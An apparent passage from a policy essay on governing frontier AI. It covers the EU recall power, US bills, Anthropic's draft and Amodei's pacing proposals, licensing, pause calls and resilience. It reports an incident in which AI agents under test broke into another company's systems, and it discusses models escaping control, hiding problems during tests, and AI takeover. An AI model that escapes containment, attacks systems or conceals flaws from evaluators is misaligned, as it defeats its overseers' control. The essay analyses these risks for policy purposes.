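This power has two large gaps. It covers only the EU market, so a developer in San Francisco could withdraw a model from Europe and keep using it at home. And a recall can't retrieve weights that people have already downloaded. The Act also exempts much research and testing before a model reaches the market, although the Commission says in its guidance that it expects developers of the largest models to manage systemic risks from the start of training.

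### The White House accord and the bills in Congress

Congress has passed no comparable law. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI. The accord's commitments are voluntary, so a company that misses a deadline breaks no law. Reuters reported on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies may choose their auditors before those standards are set.

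The main bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which members of both parties introduced in July. Its main requirements would include risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that vary with a developer's size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). OpenAI supports the audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

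The bill would also override state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53 and its counterparts in New York and Illinois. A June draft would have overridden them for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

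Anthropic had meanwhile been circulating its own draft, which Politico published on October 16. It would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm above SB 53's thresholds of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to prove its case in federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

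Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, says the draft bill would arguably make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. The court would not have to defer to the department or to outside evaluators. It would have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, users and the public, but the draft didn't require it to consider the harm from leaving the model alone. Because evaluators would need no licence, Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, expects them to compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audits.

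Hashim praised the draft's provisions on security and on containment failures, and he saw why a company might want a judge involved. He said a "capricious executive branch" had targeted Anthropic. An official who can block a model without proving anything can also use that power against a company the government dislikes. Anthropic later said that its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

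### Who has to prove what

In each of these laws and proposals, someone has to decide what happens while the evidence is unclear. If officials have to prove danger, the public bears the risk until they succeed, whereas if the developer has to prove safety, the developer and its would-be customers lose out from the delay.

| Law or proposal | Who must show what | Default while nobody knows |
|---|---|---|
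| Anthropic's October draft | The Commerce Department must prove an imminent catastrophic risk in court | The model stays available |
| SB 1047 | The developer must test first; the attorney general must prove a violation in court | The developer decides, using reasonable care |
| EU AI Act | The developer must assess risks; the Commission must justify a restriction | The model stays available until the Commission acts |
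| A licence | The developer must satisfy an agency | The model stays off the market |

Suppose regulators review 1,000 models, of which 10 are dangerous. Their test flags 8 of the dangerous models, but also 50 of the safe ones. A flagged model then has about a 14% chance of being dangerous (8 out of 58), and an unflagged one about a 0.2% chance.

A civil court usually asks whether a claim is more likely true than not. If the government had to show that a flagged model was more likely dangerous than not, with only the test as evidence, it would lose all 58 cases and all 10 dangerous models would be released. If developers had to show that the chance of danger was below 1%, regulators would block 8 dangerous models and 50 safe ones. The stricter rule is better if releasing a dangerous model does more than about six times as much harm as blocking a safe one. The harm from an engineered pandemic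 would easily exceed that threshold, while the harm from a chatbot's bad tax advice might not.

Asbestos regulation in the United States shows how heavy the government's burden of proof can be. In 1989, after about ten years of work, the Environmental Protection Agency banned most products containing asbestos. Two years later an appeals court threw out most of the ban because the agency had not shown that milder rules would be inadequate. The agency did not ban the last type of asbestos still in use until 2024. A rule that required imminent harm would have made asbestos even harder to ban, because most people who get sick from it do so decades after breathing it in.

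An AI law could take a middle course between Anthropic's draft and a licence by letting an agency stop a model for 30 days on reasonable suspicion and requiring the agency to prove its case to a judge by then. Courts already issue temporary orders on limited evidence when waiting could cause permanent harm. A company with a safe model would lose a month, but an official with a grudge could not extend the stop without convincing a judge.

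### Licensing and its critics

Licensing would require developers to show that a model is safe before they release it. Sam Altman suggested licensing AI models when he testified to the Senate in 2023, and medicines and nuclear reactors already need licences.

Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's 2025 plan for AI, disputes the comparison. He argues that nobody can define the most dangerous kinds of AI precisely enough for a statute, so a licensing law would also catch systems that would have done a lot of good. He also doesn't trust an agency to decide who may build such systems. He would rather rely on disclosure, existing law and new rules once particular problems become clear.

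Medicines do differ from general-purpose models in a way that helps his case. A company tests a drug against a named disease at a fixed dose, and the regulator compares patients who took it with those who didn't, whereas a general-purpose model has no list of uses to test.

Tests can mislead even when an AI tool has only one use. The software company Epic's tool for detecting sepsis in hospital patients appeared accurate in the company's own trials. In practice it missed two thirds of cases, partly because its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. A licensing agency that trusted the company's trials would probably have approved it.

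But an agency could license frontier models without regulating every use. It could test for a few dangers, such as help with biological weapons or the ability to escape containment, and leave the rest to ordinary law. Ball's concern about power is harder to answer, because a regulator that could refuse a licence for one reason might invent others. His alternative also works only if dangers first appear on a small scale, while lawmakers still have time to respond.

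### Calls to halt and calls to slow down

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would far outperform people at nearly every mental task. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and controllably, and strong public support. Signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.

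The ban places the burden of proof on whoever wants to build superintelligence, and it has no end date. Nobody would be responsible for deciding when scientists agreed. The main strength of the signatories' position is that it holds even if a disaster would give no warning or allow no recovery. But scientists would have to learn enough from weaker systems to agree about a stronger one that nobody had built. Otherwise the ban would be permanent in practice, even if superintelligence were safe.

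Slowing AI is a more modest idea than stopping it, and people inside the industry support it. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Fortune, 2026). One signatory, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, went further in September.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued for slowing AI now because it had begun to speed up its own development and because the break-in at Hugging Face had shown what large groups of agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with similar aims could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

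He proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same access that employees have, democratic governments and companies would agree on limits, and those governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. He said that pacing "does not mean halting" training.

Amodei said he had not supported earlier calls for a pause, such as an open letter in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He thinks waiting has become worthwhile, in terms of option value, because researchers can learn about such behaviour from current models.

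Amodei (2026) was more specific in his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposed five elements for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and rules on the pace of progress at the frontier. Under the proposal, as Parekh (2026) summarises it in *AI*, government testers or licensed outsiders could block a model's release and even its training inside the company. A company could not train or deploy a model above certain levels of ability until its safety measures had improved to match.

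This goes well beyond the draft Anthropic was circulating weeks earlier. Amodei now wants federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed, and to leave existing liability for negligence intact. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agreed with him on both points.

The speed limit is the closest thing in the plan to a pause. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. An agency could extend the wait substantially, but if it did nothing, the wait would expire.

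Anthropic will try a 14-day version by itself. It also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay.

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who wants development to stop, finds this wholly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) assumes that six more generations of models would take AI beyond human control. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days. Even that overstates the delay, because a company could keep using its previous model for the same research during each wait.

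On the same assumption, the waits Amodei wants in law would total 12 to 18 months. That roughly matches the "extra year or two" he thinks could greatly reduce the danger. But Parekh reports that Amodei estimates American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. If only the Americans waited, they would lose their whole lead, so the longer delay depends heavily on slowing China too. Amodei would use chip export controls and diplomacy to do this, and he welcomed White House steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

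Competition is also his main argument against a complete halt, which he calls "infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from it, and he believes companies can build it safely. Häggström replies that anyone on course to destroy the world should delay doing so even if their rivals don't. They disagree mostly about whether more careful engineering can make the risk small, because if it can't, slowing the race would delay a catastrophe without preventing it.

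Amodei's position deserves some suspicion because, as Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when he called for everyone to slow down. Karpf also asks whether the industry should police itself at all. An agreement among competitors to hold back a product can also break competition law, which is why Amodei wants the government to take part. His interests are a good reason for someone else to decide how long the delay should last, though they don't make the proposal wrong.

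Slowing AI development requires warning signs that appear in current models and remain valid for later ones. It also requires researchers to find and fix a problem in the time gained, which they could not do if the model hid it during tests. If companies kept buying chips during the slowdown, they might make up much of the lost time afterwards.

### Building defences instead

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who saw the July break-in as a failure of ordinary containment, think that both halting and licensing address the wrong problem. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI with electricity and the internet, technologies of a kind that changes the world greatly but usually over decades. Factories gained little from electric motors until nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, because owners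 first had to redesign their buildings and how people worked in them.

If AI spreads the same way, society will have time to notice problems and adapt. Hospitals and banks are already slow to trust new software with important decisions, and regulators often make them slower. Automated trading contributed to the "flash crash" of May 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered most of their losses within the hour. Regulators then added circuit breakers that pause trading after a sudden fall.

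Advocates of resilience would put most defences where people use AI. When someone asks a model for a persuasive email, it is impossible to tell from the request whether that person is a salesman or a fraudster, but the company running an email service can make a good guess if it detects a million copies going out. Defenders can also use AI themselves, for example to find and repair flaws in their software before attackers find them.

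Advocates of resilience would rely on many separate defences, early detection and the capacity to recover, instead of on keeping dangerous AI out of the wrong hands. Defending against an engineered disease could mean screening DNA orders, testing sewage for unfamiliar viruses and keeping vaccine factories ready. If infections double every three days, health officials who detect an outbreak two weeks earlier face about a twenty-fifth as many cases.

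Such defences work regardless of who built the AI or where. This gives them a considerable advantage over an American licence, which a foreign developer could ignore, and over a recall of open weights. The defences are also useful if the danger does not come from AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think drastic controls would themselves cause harm. As training gets cheaper, a government that wanted to keep powerful models from spreading would have to watch more and more people. The few companies permitted to build them would gain great economic and political power. If everyone depended on the same few models, a single flaw would affect everyone at once. If AI proves to be a normal technology, society would have accepted these harms unnecessarily.

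Having fewer AI developers would make the world more vulnerable to ordinary failures and abuses of power, but less vulnerable to disasters that need only one careless developer. Suppose a fault in one company's model disrupts all its customers. With 3 companies of equal size, the fault cuts off a third of users, and with 30 it cuts off about 3%. Now suppose each company has a separate 0.1% chance a year of causing a catastrophe that affects everybody. The yearly risk is about 0.3% with 3 companies and about 3% with 30.

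The July break-in is a problem for their claim that risks come mainly from deploying AI rather than developing it, and that the speed of laboratory progress therefore matters less. OpenAI's agents attacked another company while still being tested. Even if better containment would have prevented this, slow adoption by hospitals and banks does not protect against a model that escapes before anyone has adopted it.

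Resilience requires less foresight than the other approaches, because a society can prepare for an epidemic or a power cut without knowing what will cause it. But it assumes that enough people and institutions will survive the first disaster to recover and learn from it. That assumption seems reasonable for most cyberattacks and probably for most pandemics. It fails for an AI takeover, and gradual disempowerment would weaken the institutions that are supposed to respond. Narayanan and Kapoor don't accept that policy should start from such cases, because they consider loss of control to a superintelligence speculative and the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent.

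### Preparing to regulate

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock look for a policy that both sides could support. They assume there is a real possibility that AI will be as transformative as the Industrial Revolution within about ten years, and they expect its benefits to outweigh its risks. But nobody yet knows which rules it will need, so they want governments to avoid heavy regulation now while building the ability to regulate later.

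In practice, developers would report on their models through secure channels, and the law would protect employees who warned officials about a danger. Governments would hire people who can test models, and would share what they learn with allies. Agencies could update legal definitions without waiting for a new statute. Developers would also get detailed voluntary standards for protecting model weights.

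Winter and Bullock object to leaving AI to the market because competition pushes companies to neglect risks that fall on others. They also reject the precautionary principle, because strict rules could drive developers abroad and because a principle that starts from ignorance gives little guidance on what to regulate. This criticism is fair to the broadest versions of the principle but less fair to Sunstein's narrower ones, which focus on irreversible steps and cheap protections against the worst outcomes.

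They expect their programme to impose only negligible burdens on companies and to cost mainly public money. That is probably too optimistic, since it includes compulsory government tests before deployment, which can delay a release. But a delay of a few weeks is far less restrictive than a ban, and the government would learn something from the tests.

Bullock's criticism of Anthropic's October draft follows from these views. According to Hashim, the draft would never have let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or decide what counted as a safe model, and it would have stopped states from making many rules of their own. Congress would have had to pass another law whenever the first one no longer fit the technology. The EU's power to withdraw a model is closer to what Winter and Bullock recommend, because it exists before anyone needs it.

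Their best argument is that passing and enforcing a new law takes too long. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and could not enforce its rules on general-purpose models until August 2026, more than five years later. If Amodei is right that AI agents could become capable of a worldwide attack within a year, a government that started writing a law after the first clear warning would finish too late. An agency that already had trained staff and legal powers might act within weeks.

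For this to work, a clear warning has to come after the government is ready and before the harm becomes irreversible, and officials have to be willing to act on it. Facebook was slow to act on the warnings about Myanmar, and an agency could also hesitate, especially if it had to stop one of the country's most valuable companies.

Agreeing on the response in advance can reduce the hesitation. A law could require a developer whose agents break into another organisation's systems to stop training more capable models until outside evaluators confirm that it has fixed the cause. Under that rule, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta would all have had to pause in 2026. Amodei might accept such a pause, since evaluators could end it. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably say that the companies only needed to fix their test environments.
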